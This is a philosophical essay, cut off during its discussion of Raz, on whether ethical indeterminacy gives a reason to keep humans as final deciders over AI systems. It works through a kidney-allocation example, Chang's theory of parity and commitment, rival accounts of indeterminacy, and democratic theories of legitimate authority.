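# Whether ethical indeterminacy is a good reason to keep humans as final deciders

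## The argument and the kinds of indeterminacy it appeals to

Ethical indeterminacy occurs when no option in a moral choice is determinately the right one. Philosophers dispute how common it is and what gives rise to it. Some people also use the term more loosely for cases where people merely disagree about the right option or do not know which it is. Writers on artificial intelligence often argue that, since moral questions have no agreed or determinate answer, a human should be the final decider, meaning the one whose choice settles a case and cannot be overruled by anyone in the same procedure.

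Take a hospital with a single kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has waited 5 years for one and has an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited 3 and has no dependents. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put a fuller version of this case to survey participants, and the answers split almost evenly, 52.9 percent for A and 47.1 percent for B. (The fuller version also gave each patient's weight and likely working hours after surgery, so the percentages strictly belong to that version.)

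### From "no right answer" to "a human should decide"

Many people look at a split like that and conclude that the choice belongs to a person. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave a compact version of the reasoning in November 2025. Schneier on Security's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) divides decisions into fact-based ones, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, and judgment-based ones, in which values conflict. For the tumour, one should take the more accurate tool. For a question like immigration policy there is "no single 'right' answer", and Schneier expects that "the fundamental value judgments will likely remain our domain." That last phrase is a forecast, but the essay opens by asking which roles should stay exclusively human, so it is fair to read it as a recommendation too. Set out as premises:

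1. Where a question has a correct answer, the decision should go to whoever, or whatever, finds that answer most reliably.
2. Moral choices in which values conflict have no single correct answer.
3. So on such choices no machine can beat people at finding the correct answer.
4. Therefore a human being should make the final decision.

The step from "no single correct answer" to "no machine can beat people at finding it" is sound, but a choice without a single right answer can still have plenty of wrong ones. Giving the kidney to a third patient whose body would certainly reject it would be a mistake whatever one thinks of A and B, and a machine might well be better at avoiding such mistakes.

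If no answer is correct, people are no better than machines at finding the correct one, and neither is better than a coin toss or a first-come queue. To conclude that humans should decide, the argument needs a further premise, roughly that where no answer is correct, the choice should fall to those who have some feature F, which people have and machines lack. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on what F is and whether F has anything to do with indeterminacy.

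The argument depends heavily on that premise, because its starting point is compatible with quite different conclusions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) write that in kidney allocation "often there is no single objective correct answer" and that such decisions rest on human moral judgment. They conclude that a well-aligned model should represent the full range of morally plausible human judgments, including disagreement and indecision. This is a conclusion about how to build the model, and it does not require a person to make each choice.

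Other writers do supply F. The Decision Lab's *Why Humans, Not Algorithms, Must Keep Authority Over Ethical Decisions*, an essay from a behavioural science consultancy, offers several. It argues that a language model recommends "without anything at stake", that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and that people find out what they care about by working through difficult decisions. These may be good reasons, but they don't depend on indeterminacy, because they would be just as good if every moral question had a provable answer. The essay even grants that a machine's moral output "may be correct".

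Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, keeps the link between indeterminacy and the need for human deciders. One of his examples is whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most, which is close to the choice between A and B. He holds that such questions have no right answer and that people shape who they are by settling them, so delegating them gives up part of human agency. Indeterminacy matters to this argument because the lack of a right answer leaves people room to shape themselves. The premise about self-shaping fits choosing a career more obviously than deciding which stranger gets a kidney, though Kozlovski extends it to a society's commitments.

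### Five conditions under one phrase

"No single right answer" can describe at least five conditions, and they do not license the same inferences.

| Condition | One-line test | The kidney case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disagreement | Do people who accept the same facts give conflicting answers? | Yes, almost half and half |
| Normative uncertainty | Would a morally wiser adviser have an answer to give? | If so, the doctor simply does not know it yet |
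| Vagueness, or indeterminacy proper | Would drawing an arbitrary line close the question? | Yes for who counts as a "dependent"; doubtful for the whole choice |
| Incomparability | Is there nothing to say about how the options compare, however much one of them changes? | Apparently not: if B would gain only a month, A has the better claim |
| Parity | Does a small improvement fail to tip the choice, although the options are comparable? | Apparently yes: one more month for A settles nothing |

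Disagreement is the easiest of these to observe and the weakest evidence of indeterminacy. If the true principle is that a kidney should go where it adds the most years of life, B should have it, and a small majority of the survey's answers were wrong. A near-even split does not rule that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that even J. L. Mackie, who used the diversity of moral codes to argue that there are no moral facts, accepted that this diversity does not directly imply his conclusion. Scientists also disagree about questions that have answers. People can reach opposite moral views because they are wrong about the facts (disputes over the death penalty often turn on beliefs about its effects), because a view suits their interests, or because they have not thought very hard.

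Some moral disagreement, which philosophers call radical, might survive the removal of all such distortions, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Even a defender of objective moral truth can grant that some contested questions have no determinate answer. But the questions that look most plausibly vague are mostly not the ones that competent people dispute most fiercely. Someone who noticed that a question was indeterminate would presumably stop holding a confident view about it, so a fierce and lasting dispute suggests, if anything, that the parties think the question has a right answer.

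Disagreement also doesn't settle how to decide, let alone who should. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) contrasts moral disagreement with two simpler kinds. If two people disagree about whether the cinema is open, their beliefs are evidence about a fact. If one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement, in Robinson's sense, concerns a fact, but it could call for either treatment, or for simply applying a moral theory. In the kidney case, a theory that counts only years of life picks B. A compromise might be a lottery weighted 53 to 47. Treating the answers as evidence would shift one's view very slightly towards A. A hospital committee or a program could carry out any of these procedures, and Robinson poses the whole problem for an imaginary "AI Decider".

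Uncertainty is closer to disagreement than to indeterminacy, though it can feel like either. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) illustrates the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy with a borrowed example. A voter may have promised at a party to vote for Mary as party president, and has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In one version, she cannot remember whether she promised, though there is a fact about whether she did. In the other, she remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and she was borderline drunk, so the full facts do not settle whether she made a promise. The first version is uncertainty about an ordinary fact. Normative uncertainty also involves not knowing an answer that exists, as when the voter knows that she promised but not whether the promise outweighs the better policies.

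A doctor who finds the cases for A and B equally persuasive can say that she is unsure, but she needs a further argument to say that there is no answer. An unsure doctor has reason to keep thinking or to ask someone wiser. If there is only disagreement and uncertainty, then there is an answer to find, and the popular argument's first premise implies that the decision should go to whoever is better at finding it, human or not.

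When a case is vague, no further information would settle it. Williams traces moral indeterminacy to the wording of moral rules and to the weighing of different goods. As an example of the first, a father who only needs help with his shopping is a borderline dependent, and more facts about him will not change that. On the second, Williams follows the philosopher John Broome in thinking there is no fact about how much extra art for poor children is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. Similarly, there may be no fact about how many years of B's life are worth A's two extra years of waiting. One sign of indeterminacy is a sorites series, a chain of tiny steps between clear cases. Suppose B should have the kidney if B would gain forty years, and A should have it if B would gain only a month. If B's gain is shortened from forty years a day at a time, no single day seems to change who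 should get the kidney.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that weighing problems are not vague, because stipulating an answer does not settle them. If the hospital declares that help with shopping makes a parent a dependent, the question is closed, but if it declares that A's claim is better than B's, it is still an open question whether A's claim really is better. Most writers on the subject instead explain such comparisons by some kind of indeterminacy. Some of them, including Williams, attribute the sense that the question is still open to high stakes or to the knowledge that other people would have stipulated differently.

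The case for incomparability and the case for parity both start from an argument about small improvements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. Let A+ be patient A with one extra month of life to gain, and everything else the same. A+ has a better claim than A. If A and B had exactly equal claims, A+ would therefore have a better claim than B:

A+ > A and A = B, so A+ > B.

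Yet someone torn between A and B will probably still be torn between A+ and B. If so, A and B were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them. The entry calls such options "incommensurable". The argument is less decisive than it looks, because a person who didn't know the true ranking, or who faced a vague one, would hesitate over the extra month in the same way.

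Incomparability is the stronger claim that no positive relation of value holds between the options. Chang's reply uses another chain, which starts with a version of B who would gain only a month. A plainly has a better claim than this B, so the two are comparable. B's gain then grows a month at a time until it reaches 20 years. If no change that small, along a single dimension, can make comparable options incomparable, then A and the original B are comparable too. The principle has critics, and the chain looks uncomfortably like a sorites, in which repeating a seemingly harmless step often enough leads to a false conclusion.

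If Chang is right, A and B are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity, and she calls a choice between options on a par a hard choice. In *Human in the Loop!*, she claims that the options themselves never forbid tossing a coin under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never permit it when they are on a par. This seems too strong for uncertainty, because a doctor who is 70 percent confident that B should have the kidney has a reason not to toss. For vagueness and incomparability, though, the claim is a problem for the popular argument, because if a coin may settle who gets the kidney, it is hard to see why a machine may not.

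### What the human would be deciding

Even with the missing premise in place, "a human should decide" could describe three different jobs.

A person might write the rule. For example, a committee could score each patient by years of life gained, plus *w* points for every year of waiting, plus *d* points for a dependent. A scores 10 + 5*w* + *d* and B scores 20 + 3*w*, so A gets the kidney whenever 2*w* + *d* is greater than 10. If *w* = 1 and *d* = 5, it goes to B, by 23 points to 20. If *w* is 3 instead, it goes to A, by 30 to 29. By choosing *w* and *d*, the committee settles the case without having heard of either patient. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes similar research on donated livers in the United States. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies, each of which ranks the candidates automatically once its parameters are set. They then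 identified the policies that nobody could improve in one respect, such as total deaths or fairness between regions, without making them worse in another. They left the choice among those policies to the policy community.

A person might instead decide each case, choosing between A and B with or without a machine's advice. Or a person might hold a veto or hear appeals, so that the machine's ranking stands unless a surgeon blocks it or B's family asks for a review. Chang's examples of a "human in the loop" include weapons that only a person may launch, weapons whose strikes a person may abort, and programs for which a person sets the weights. Someone with a veto is a final decider only if nobody can reverse the veto, and only for the cases that come before them.

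Schneier's own proposal mixes these jobs. People work out the rules, machines apply them and "kick the hard cases back to us". Wang's work gives a reason to doubt that the last part is simple. A program that adds up weighted scores ranks every pair of patients or declares a tie, so it never registers a choice as hard. A program that instead lists every option no other option beats on all counts will flag far too much. A patient who would gain forty years and a patient who would gain a month but has waited a day longer would both be on the list, and that choice is easy. (Wang treats large language models separately, since they can at least describe a choice as hard.)

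The three jobs also need different amounts of support. If people must settle whatever the reasons leave open, a committee that fixes *w* and *d* has arguably done so already, and having a person then review A and B one by one would need some other justification.

In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader named Keith Douglas asked whether the line between human and machine decisions is supposed to rest on people being better at this or on the matter being so difficult that caution is wise. Either answer could supply the argument's missing premise. The first is a premise about competence, that people make better moral decisions than machines do, including about which options are plainly wrong. The second is about safety, that a human last word limits the damage when a machine's judgment fails. The literature offers at least two more. One is about a special human capacity, that when reasons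 leave a choice open, people can settle it by their own commitment and machines cannot. Another is about legitimacy, that only people, or institutions that answer to them, have the right to make binding choices for others who disagree.

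## The view that people must settle choices which reasons leave open

Ruth Chang makes the most developed case for a special human capacity. She claims that people must themselves settle choices between options that are on a par. This is narrower than the popular argument, since she does not ask for humans to have the last word on every moral question. In *Human in the Loop!* she even opposes a general ban on machines that choose for us, partly because such machines already decide what news people read and who gets a mortgage.

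### Why a higher salary does not settle it

Chang's main example in *Hard Choices* (2017) is a choice between a career in law, which offers the financial security the chooser craves, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. Suppose she finds neither career better for her. A slightly higher salary would improve law, but she may still find it no better than philosophy. If so, the small-improvement argument, with salary in place of patient A's extra month of life, implies that the two careers are not equally good either.

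Every comparison has to be about how good the options are as careers for her, which Chang calls the covering consideration. The argument would be invalid if it switched to income in the second comparison.

One objection, which also applies to the kidney case, is that the chooser may not know which option is better. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. Neither tastes better than the other. She then adds enough whipped cream to the pie to be sure that it has improved, and still neither tastes better. She does not seem to have missed any fact about her own enjoyment.

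If desserts can be related in this way, perhaps careers can too. For careers, Chang asks only for practical certainty, meaning enough confidence for the stakes, as when someone walks on to work without going back to check the kitchen lights. She grants that this is harder to reach as the stakes rise. The argument is therefore difficult to apply in a hospital, where the stakes of allocating a kidney are very high and nobody has first-person authority over whether patient A or patient B has the better claim to it. It is most secure for choices like desserts, where people care least about keeping a human in charge.

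In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang rejects the assumption that comparable things must be better, worse or equal, which she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, and proposes parity in its place. She asks us to think of the difference in value between two options as having a size and, sometimes, a direction. When one option is better, the difference points towards it. When they are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero but points towards neither. She thinks this can happen when options differ greatly in quality but belong to the same neighbourhood of value overall, as two very different student essays may both deserve a B. She acknowledges that "neighbourhood" is a rough notion.

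Two options can also each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. Law with the higher salary and law without it are both on a par with philosophy, but law with the higher salary is better than law without it.

### What a commitment adds

Chang proposes that someone whose reasons don't settle a hard choice can create new ones. Most reasons are what Chang calls given reasons, which are facts about the options that count for or against them whatever the chooser does. But a person can also commit to some feature of an option, much as parents commit to a child's needs. If the woman choosing a career commits to intellectual excitement, the excitement of philosophy becomes a further, will-based reason for her, and she may now have most reason to be a philosopher. Another person with the same two options might commit to financial security and have most reason to practise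 law. Neither has made a mistake. Chang attaches so much importance to hard choices because each person has partly made herself into someone who has those reasons.

Chang calls the ability to create reasons in this way a normative power. A person's given reasons limit this power, so nobody can create a reason for murder by committing to it. The power is also private. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs no one else to receive it, and the person who made it can withdraw it a moment later.

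Chang gives two arguments that people can make something a reason by willing it to be one. The first is that willing this presupposes that one can succeed, as stipulating the meaning of a word does. The second is that if all our reasons came from outside us, we would be their slaves. Neither argument seems decisive. Casting a spell also presupposes that spells can work, which doesn't show that they do. A sceptic could say that the woman's commitment changes what she wants and what she would regret, and that these changes supply reasons of the ordinary sort. Chang denies that commitment reduces to desire, intention or planning, and her view depends heavily on that claim.

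A person who has this power may not use it. According to *Hard Choices*, it is also rational to drift, which means choosing an option without standing behind anything in it. Someone might drift into law because it is safe or because it will please her parents. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang said that following one's parents' wishes in everything need not be irrational, but that it gives up part of one's agency, and that drifting "would be a shame".

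This concession matters more than Chang acknowledges. If it is rational to drift into law because one's parents would like it, it is hard to see why drifting into law because a program recommended it would be irrational. Something may be lost, but the loss looks like a much stronger reason for letting people keep such decisions if they want them than for requiring them to.

### A machine that hands over its hard cases

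In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) turns the theory into a design she calls the Parity Framework. The framework changes what goes into a decision-making system, how widely people use it, and what comes out.

The inputs to a system built to Chang's design would be judgments about value, such as "Arun is a productive worker", instead of stand-ins for value. Ideally the judgments would come from people in a position to know. Chang's cautionary example is a recruitment tool at Amazon. The company wanted the best candidates, but the tool favoured applicants who resembled past hires, most of whom were men, and it marked down applications that mentioned such things as a women's chess club. Chang also wants many small systems, one for each family of choices in which the same values matter. Hospitals and factories, for example, would need different hiring algorithms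 because a good hire in one differs from a good hire in the other.

The third change gives people a role in the decision. Most systems, she says, can recommend one option, recommend the other or call for a coin toss. Hers could also report a hard choice. Suppose it finds that Arun is more productive, that Bing is a more creative colleague, and that they are on a par overall. It passes both files to the hiring committee. If the committee commits, on the firm's behalf, to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead. It applies the new weight to later applicants but doesn't change its earlier rankings. If the committee merely drifts towards Arun, the program records the choice and leaves the weights unchanged.

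According to Chang, having the program predict the commitment to save time would not work, however accurate the prediction. On her theory, a commitment creates value only if somebody makes it, so a program that relied on a forecast would be acting on values the firm does not yet have. It would then treat later choices as easy when, by the firm's real values, they were still hard. This follows if commitments create value as she describes, but if they only reveal or alter preferences, a good forecast might be enough.

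The framework is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and whose focuses include recruitment and an app for personal decisions. Chang accepts that the human step would make such systems slow, and thinks that fields full of hard choices may be bad places to use AI.

The committee sees only the cases that the program sends it. When the program wrongly treats a choice as easy, no person commits to an option, and the program in effect makes the final decision. People remain the final deciders on hard choices only if the program is already good at the delicate task of recognizing when reasons leave a choice open.

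### Whether machines could do the settling

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same theory to argue for stricter limits. On this view, machine learning in general, like a kidney-scoring program, cannot represent parity because it needs an objective function, a formula that reduces success to a single number. Goodman concludes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve".

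Goodman's test case is fairness in hiring. A designer might want men and women to have equal chances of a job offer, or might want equally qualified men and women to have equal chances, and the literature contains more than twenty such definitions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that several attractive fairness conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman takes the competing definitions to be on a par, so that only people can commit to one. But two definitions can conflict even when one is plainly better for the job at hand, so incompatibility doesn't establish parity. Goodman also doesn't test whether a small improvement to either definition would make it the better choice. Nor does his conclusion put a person in charge of individual cases, since he says that once people have committed to a definition, they can build it into the system, which then applies it.

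It also does not follow that AI cannot handle hard choices just because one number cannot represent parity. Chang instead concludes that engineers should build systems that do represent parity. In her view, those systems would still be unable to make the commitment.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, agree that robots cannot commit. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others ought to respect, so its selection creates no new reason. They also doubt that people can commit on a robot's behalf. Suppose designers program a robot always to prefer P to R, two options that are on a par. The robot then never faces that hard choice, but it may face another one between P and a slightly better R. The designers may also have lacked the standing to settle the matter in advance. For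 comparison, nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting, and someone who rigs a voting machine controls the result without exercising the voters' right to choose.

A user could still make each choice as it came up. A delivery robot might stop and phone its owner, for example, though it would then be less autonomous. If this is right, a committee that sets the weights for kidney allocation in advance has a problem, because Chang's theory would seem to require someone to commit in the particular case. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting a closer look at a simpler answer, which is to treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and let the robot choose at random.

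Kozlovski argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure. If a best answer exists, people act as detectives trying to find it, and a machine may be better at that. If the options are on a par, people are "authors" and should keep the choice. He rejects reserving choices for people because the stakes are high, since we already let software trade stocks and drive cars. He also rejects reserving choices because they are personal. If there were a correct answer about which job suits someone, he argues, it would be absurd to ignore it merely because the decision was personal.

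This principle is clear enough but harder to apply, because someone must first work out whether a choice has a best answer, and the detective and the author may feel equally torn.

### If hard choices are only indeterminate

Everything so far assumes that hard choices are cases of parity. If they are instead cases of indeterminacy proper, Chang permits a coin toss, because someone who faces a vague concept may make it precise in either direction. On her view, then, indeterminacy proper gives humans no special claim to decide. Defenders of the popular argument can appeal to her view only if they replace "there is no determinate answer" with the more demanding claim that the options are on a par.

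Her main rivals think there is no such further category. In John Broome's picture, as Laitinen and Sahlgren summarise it, we compare Stonehenge with each of a row of churches, which runs from the very impressive to the unimpressive. Some churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less. The churches in between form a zone where it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive. On this account, hard choices are just choices inside the zone.

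Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, uses an example to defend the same reduction. Someone has a box of goods to give either to an arts charity, which would produce 20 units of artistic good, or to a homelessness charity, which would produce 25 units of relief from suffering. Let *a* be the weight on art and 1 − *a* the weight on relief. Williams supposes that the right value of *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that there is no further fact about what it is.

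| Weight on art | Arts charity | Homelessness charity | Arts charity with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The homelessness charity is better at one end of the range of weights, and the arts charity is better at the other. A small bonus for the arts charity changes neither result. Chang posited a fourth relation to explain this behaviour, but the reduction explains it without one. The reduction also shows where Williams would resist the small-improvement argument, which requires that neither charity is better. For almost every weight in the range, one charity is better than the other, so the giver is entitled to say only that neither is *determinately* better.

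Chang's main objection is that stipulating an answer closes the question in a borderline case but not in a hard choice. If Jack has to sort people into the bald and the not bald, and Herbert is a borderline case, Jack can put him in either group and forget about it. Williams answers that Jack is relaxed because nothing depends on how he classifies Herbert. In Williams's example, Alpha is about to enter a device that will scramble her mind and body so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who steps out, Omega, is still her. Alpha will receive some goods, and she must choose who does forced labour in exchange: Omega, or a stranger called Beta whose burden would be much lighter. If Omega is Alpha, she should choose Omega, because the goods went to her. If not, she should choose Beta as the lesser evil. The difficulty comes from vagueness about identity, yet deciding by coin toss would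 seem callous.

That is a good reply. It suggests that our dislike of flipping a coin depends on the stakes and not on whether the options are on a par, which gives some reason to doubt Chang's claim that a coin is always permissible under indeterminacy.

If Broome and Williams are right, hard choices give us no reason to require a human decider, whether Chang or Williams is right about tossing coins. On their view, there is no separate relation of parity that would require a special human power. The giver who picks a charity makes what Williams describes as a groundless judgment call, which commits the giver to similar calls later. A program could do much the same by picking a weight from the permitted range and keeping to it. If Chang is right about coins, the program may settle every hard choice at random. If Williams is right about them, tossing a coin is often callous, but that objection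 applies as much to a surgeon who doesn't take the patients seriously as to a careless program.

### Spotting a hard choice and resolving one

The dispute may matter less to engineers than to philosophers. Chang accepts that a mathematical model that allows for hard choices could be useful even if parity were the wrong account of them. Kangyu Wang's work on AI agents shows what such a model might look like.

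Wang divides the difficulty into an Identification Problem and a Resolution Problem. The first, which the kidney-scoring programs ran into, is that systems built to optimise cannot tell which choices are hard. People's past choices are poor evidence for teaching them the difference. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have been torn at first and then persuaded herself, and the record of her choice would be the same in each case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a related doubt about training systems on people's choices between two options, since a single person's values can conflict irreducibly.

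Wang's tentative solution is an ensemble, a set of scoring models that differ slightly in their weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the system ranks that option first. If every model scores the options equally, the system treats them as equally good. If the models rank the options differently, it labels the choice hard. Suppose the ensemble consists of the two versions of the kidney formula, with one point and with three points for each year of waiting. The first scores B higher and the second scores A higher, so the choice is hard. Giving A one more month of life changes neither ranking, so the choice stays hard and the system passes the small-improvement test using ordinary arithmetic. But if B would gain only a month, both models score A higher and nobody needs to be consulted.

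Nobody has shown that this proposal works in practice, and Wang presents it as a conceptual exploration. The proposal also moves some of the human judgment to deciding which weights are permissible. The wider the permissible range, the more cases go to the committee, from almost none to most of them.

Wang does not assume that people should take over whenever a choice is labelled hard. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk in a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. The same probably applies to automated trading and to some medical and military uses. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a system facing a value conflict must weight the values implicitly, break ties arbitrarily or defer to human judgment each time, and that the last option "does not scale". Chang can answer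 that AI is unsuited to such fields, but human drivers have no time to commit themselves in an emergency either.

The Resolution Problem concerns what happens after a system has identified a hard choice. To resolve the choice in Wang's sense, an agent must come to prefer one option through deliberation that changes its own priorities. Wang takes it as fact that no known technology lets an AI agent do this as people do. Some systems revise their own goals to a degree, but within limits people designed and for people's purposes. Wang's case for a human advantage therefore depends partly on the state of technology, unlike Laitinen and Sahlgren's claim that a robot's choices lack the standing to create reasons. Wang is also unsure that engineers should want to give AI this ability, because a system that can rewrite its priorities might do so in dangerous ways.

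That leaves three ways to deal with a hard choice: pass it to a person, pick at random, or build a machine that can resolve it. Chang would see something wrong with picking at random even between Lisbon and Barcelona. Wang thinks it is fine in that case but often inappropriate in more serious ones. On this approach, the right method depends on speed, stakes and risk. Parity or indeterminacy may show that a choice is hard, but it doesn't determine which of the three methods to use.

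### From one's own career to a stranger's kidney

Someone who chooses between law and philosophy will live with the result, and the commitment helps to form their own identity. In the kidney case, the surgeon makes the commitment but the patients live with the result. A surgeon who commits to rewarding long waits may gain a reason to favour patient A, but it is much less clear that patient B, who will go without a kidney, has any reason to accept the decision.

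Chang's account of commitment makes the problem worse, because a person can commit alone, without anyone else's agreement, and two people can commit in opposite ways without either making a mistake. One surgeon may commit to waiting time and give the kidney to A, while a colleague commits to years of life and gives it to B. The outcome would then depend on who was on duty. In careers this variety is part of the attraction, since different people make different lives for themselves, but to B the surgeon's decision would look much like a coin toss that nobody acknowledged.

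Chang might accept some of this. She holds that when courts reach different decisions about sentences or foster care, part of the variation reflects several legitimate answers rather than error. Even if so, a child with two equally defensible placements still has a complaint if an official chose between them as part of a project of self-creation. The official may also have drifted into the choice without committing to anything, which is rational too, and nobody else can tell drifting from commitment. In Chang's hiring example, a committee can report a commitment it never made without the program detecting it, and it could presumably deceive the applicants as well.

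The better answer is that the official commits on behalf of an institution. This is how Chang describes the hiring committee, and Kozlovski asks whether "we as a society" should put the worst off first. This works fairly well for a private firm, because the firm is deciding what sort of firm to be and the job is its own to give. But a hospital doesn't own a donated kidney, and patients have not usually joined the hospital in any shared project. Its commitment can settle something for B only if there is some reason why the hospital, or the public body behind it, may decide for people who would have chosen differently. The power to commit isn't such a reason, since the surgeon, the colleague down the corridor and B all have it.

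## The view that disagreement calls for legitimate authority

To decide for both patients, the hospital needs legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. Whether people believe that a decider has this right is a separate question, which surveys can answer. Some political philosophers think that when people disagree about a moral question but must still act together, who has the right to decide matters more than who has the best answer. This is probably the strongest form of the popular argument, because it doesn't depend on people being wiser than machines or able to create reasons.

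### Deciding together without agreeing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics* that these arise when citizens feel the need for a common decision or course of action but disagree about what it should be. People who disagree about whether sorbet tastes better than apple pie don't need a common decision, because each can order what she likes. They do need one if they disagree about what to do with a single kidney, since they cannot each apply their own policy to it.

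Waldron's solution to disagreement is to vote. In passages quoted in *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2002), he describes majority decision as a way of respecting persons, because it gives each person's view equal weight. Someone who loses the vote can still think the majority is wrong, but her judgment counted as much as anyone else's.

Thomas Christiano gives a fuller argument for an equal say in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He thinks society should advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves. Even sincere judgments are fallible, and they tend to favour people's own interests and reflect their own experience. Young people may find it obvious that years of life should count most, while people who have spent years on dialysis may feel the same about waiting time. If one group could impose its view, everyone else would have reason to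 think that society took their interests less seriously. Christiano argues that an equal say lets people see that society treats them as equals even when they disagree about the result. For the same reason, a majority that takes away some people's votes or basic liberties loses its authority over them.

Neither argument depends on ethical indeterminacy. Waldron has argued that it makes little difference here whether there are objective moral truths, since people would still disagree about what they are and would have no agreed way of finding out. Kyle Murray thinks this is too hasty, and uses Waldron's work to illustrate the dangers of doing constitutional theory without enough moral philosophy. But the need for a common decision seems at least as pressing if there is a right answer, because people who all accepted that neither A nor B had determinately the better claim might happily settle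 for a lottery.

David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that fairness cannot be all there is to democracy, because flipping a coin is also fair and is much cheaper than an election. A coin flip even gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero. If it is still an unacceptable way to make laws, that is probably because we expect voters' views to be at least somewhat intelligent. Estlund compares democracy to a jury. A jailer should not release a convicted prisoner whom he privately believes to be innocent, even if the verdict is wrong. But this duty depends on trials having some tendency to reach correct verdicts, so nobody would owe much respect to a court that chose the guilty at random.

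Estlund's theory gives people's judgments a role because some answers are better than others, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base human authority on indeterminacy. If there is no fact about whether A or B should get the kidney, a vote is no more accurate than a coin toss, and Estlund's reason for preferring the vote disappears, at least for that choice. A vote might still be better at excluding plainly wrong options.

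### Why being right does not make someone the boss

Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever is most accurate should therefore make the decision. His reply, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We defer to doctors about our health, but a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life and still have no right to perform it if the patient refuses.

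Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund requires that its justification be acceptable to all qualified points of view. These exclude the views of the crazy and the vicious, whose objections carry no moral weight, but include those of many people who are simply mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Much the same argument applies to a program with excellent moral judgment. If the program rightly gives B the kidney, A could still reasonably doubt that it was right, because there is no independent outcome against which A could check the program's moral judgments.

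The economist Bryan Caplan, who debated Estlund, was unpersuaded, remarking in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Estlund grants in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too. He thinks there can be legitimate bosses, but that knowing best is not enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

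The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose work Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, offers another reply. Brennan accepts that expertise is not sufficient for authority, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. If he is right, a hospital committee that made terrible decisions could lose its claim to decide, and that loss would not give a more accurate program a claim of its own. Showing that a machine lacks authority therefore doesn't show that the people it would replace have any.

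John Danaher applies Estlund's argument to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. Setting aside the usual worries about privacy, he worries that people may be unable to take part in or understand decisions made by complex systems, which would threaten the legitimacy of those decisions even if they were good. He is pessimistic about the remedies, since resisting such systems means giving up their benefits, and the systems are hard to make intelligible enough for people to participate meaningfully.

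How far Danaher's argument against opaque deciders applies to the kidney case depends on the machine. Anyone who can do simple arithmetic can check the scoring formula, with its weights *w* for waiting and *d* for a dependent. A neural network trained on thousands of past transplants could be much harder to understand. But so could a surgeon's intuition, and her explanation may not describe what actually moved her, so the argument also applies to some human deciders.

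### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is much more favorable to letting machines decide. *The Problem of Authority* restates and defends his service conception, on which the point of an authority is to help people act on reasons they already have. The conception's central test is the normal justification thesis. Roughly, one party has authority over a person if that person would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying that party than by relying on their own judgment. Raz's standard example is an arbitrator. Two people ask her to settle their dispute on the reasons that already apply to them, and once she has decided, they are supposed to act on her decision instead of weighing those reasons again.

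The test requires neither votes nor a human authority. If a dosing program is better than an anaesthetist at working out how much of a drug a patient needs, the anaesthetist has reason to follow it. If a program were better than the hospital at weighing the claims of A and B, the hospital would seem to have reason to follow it too.

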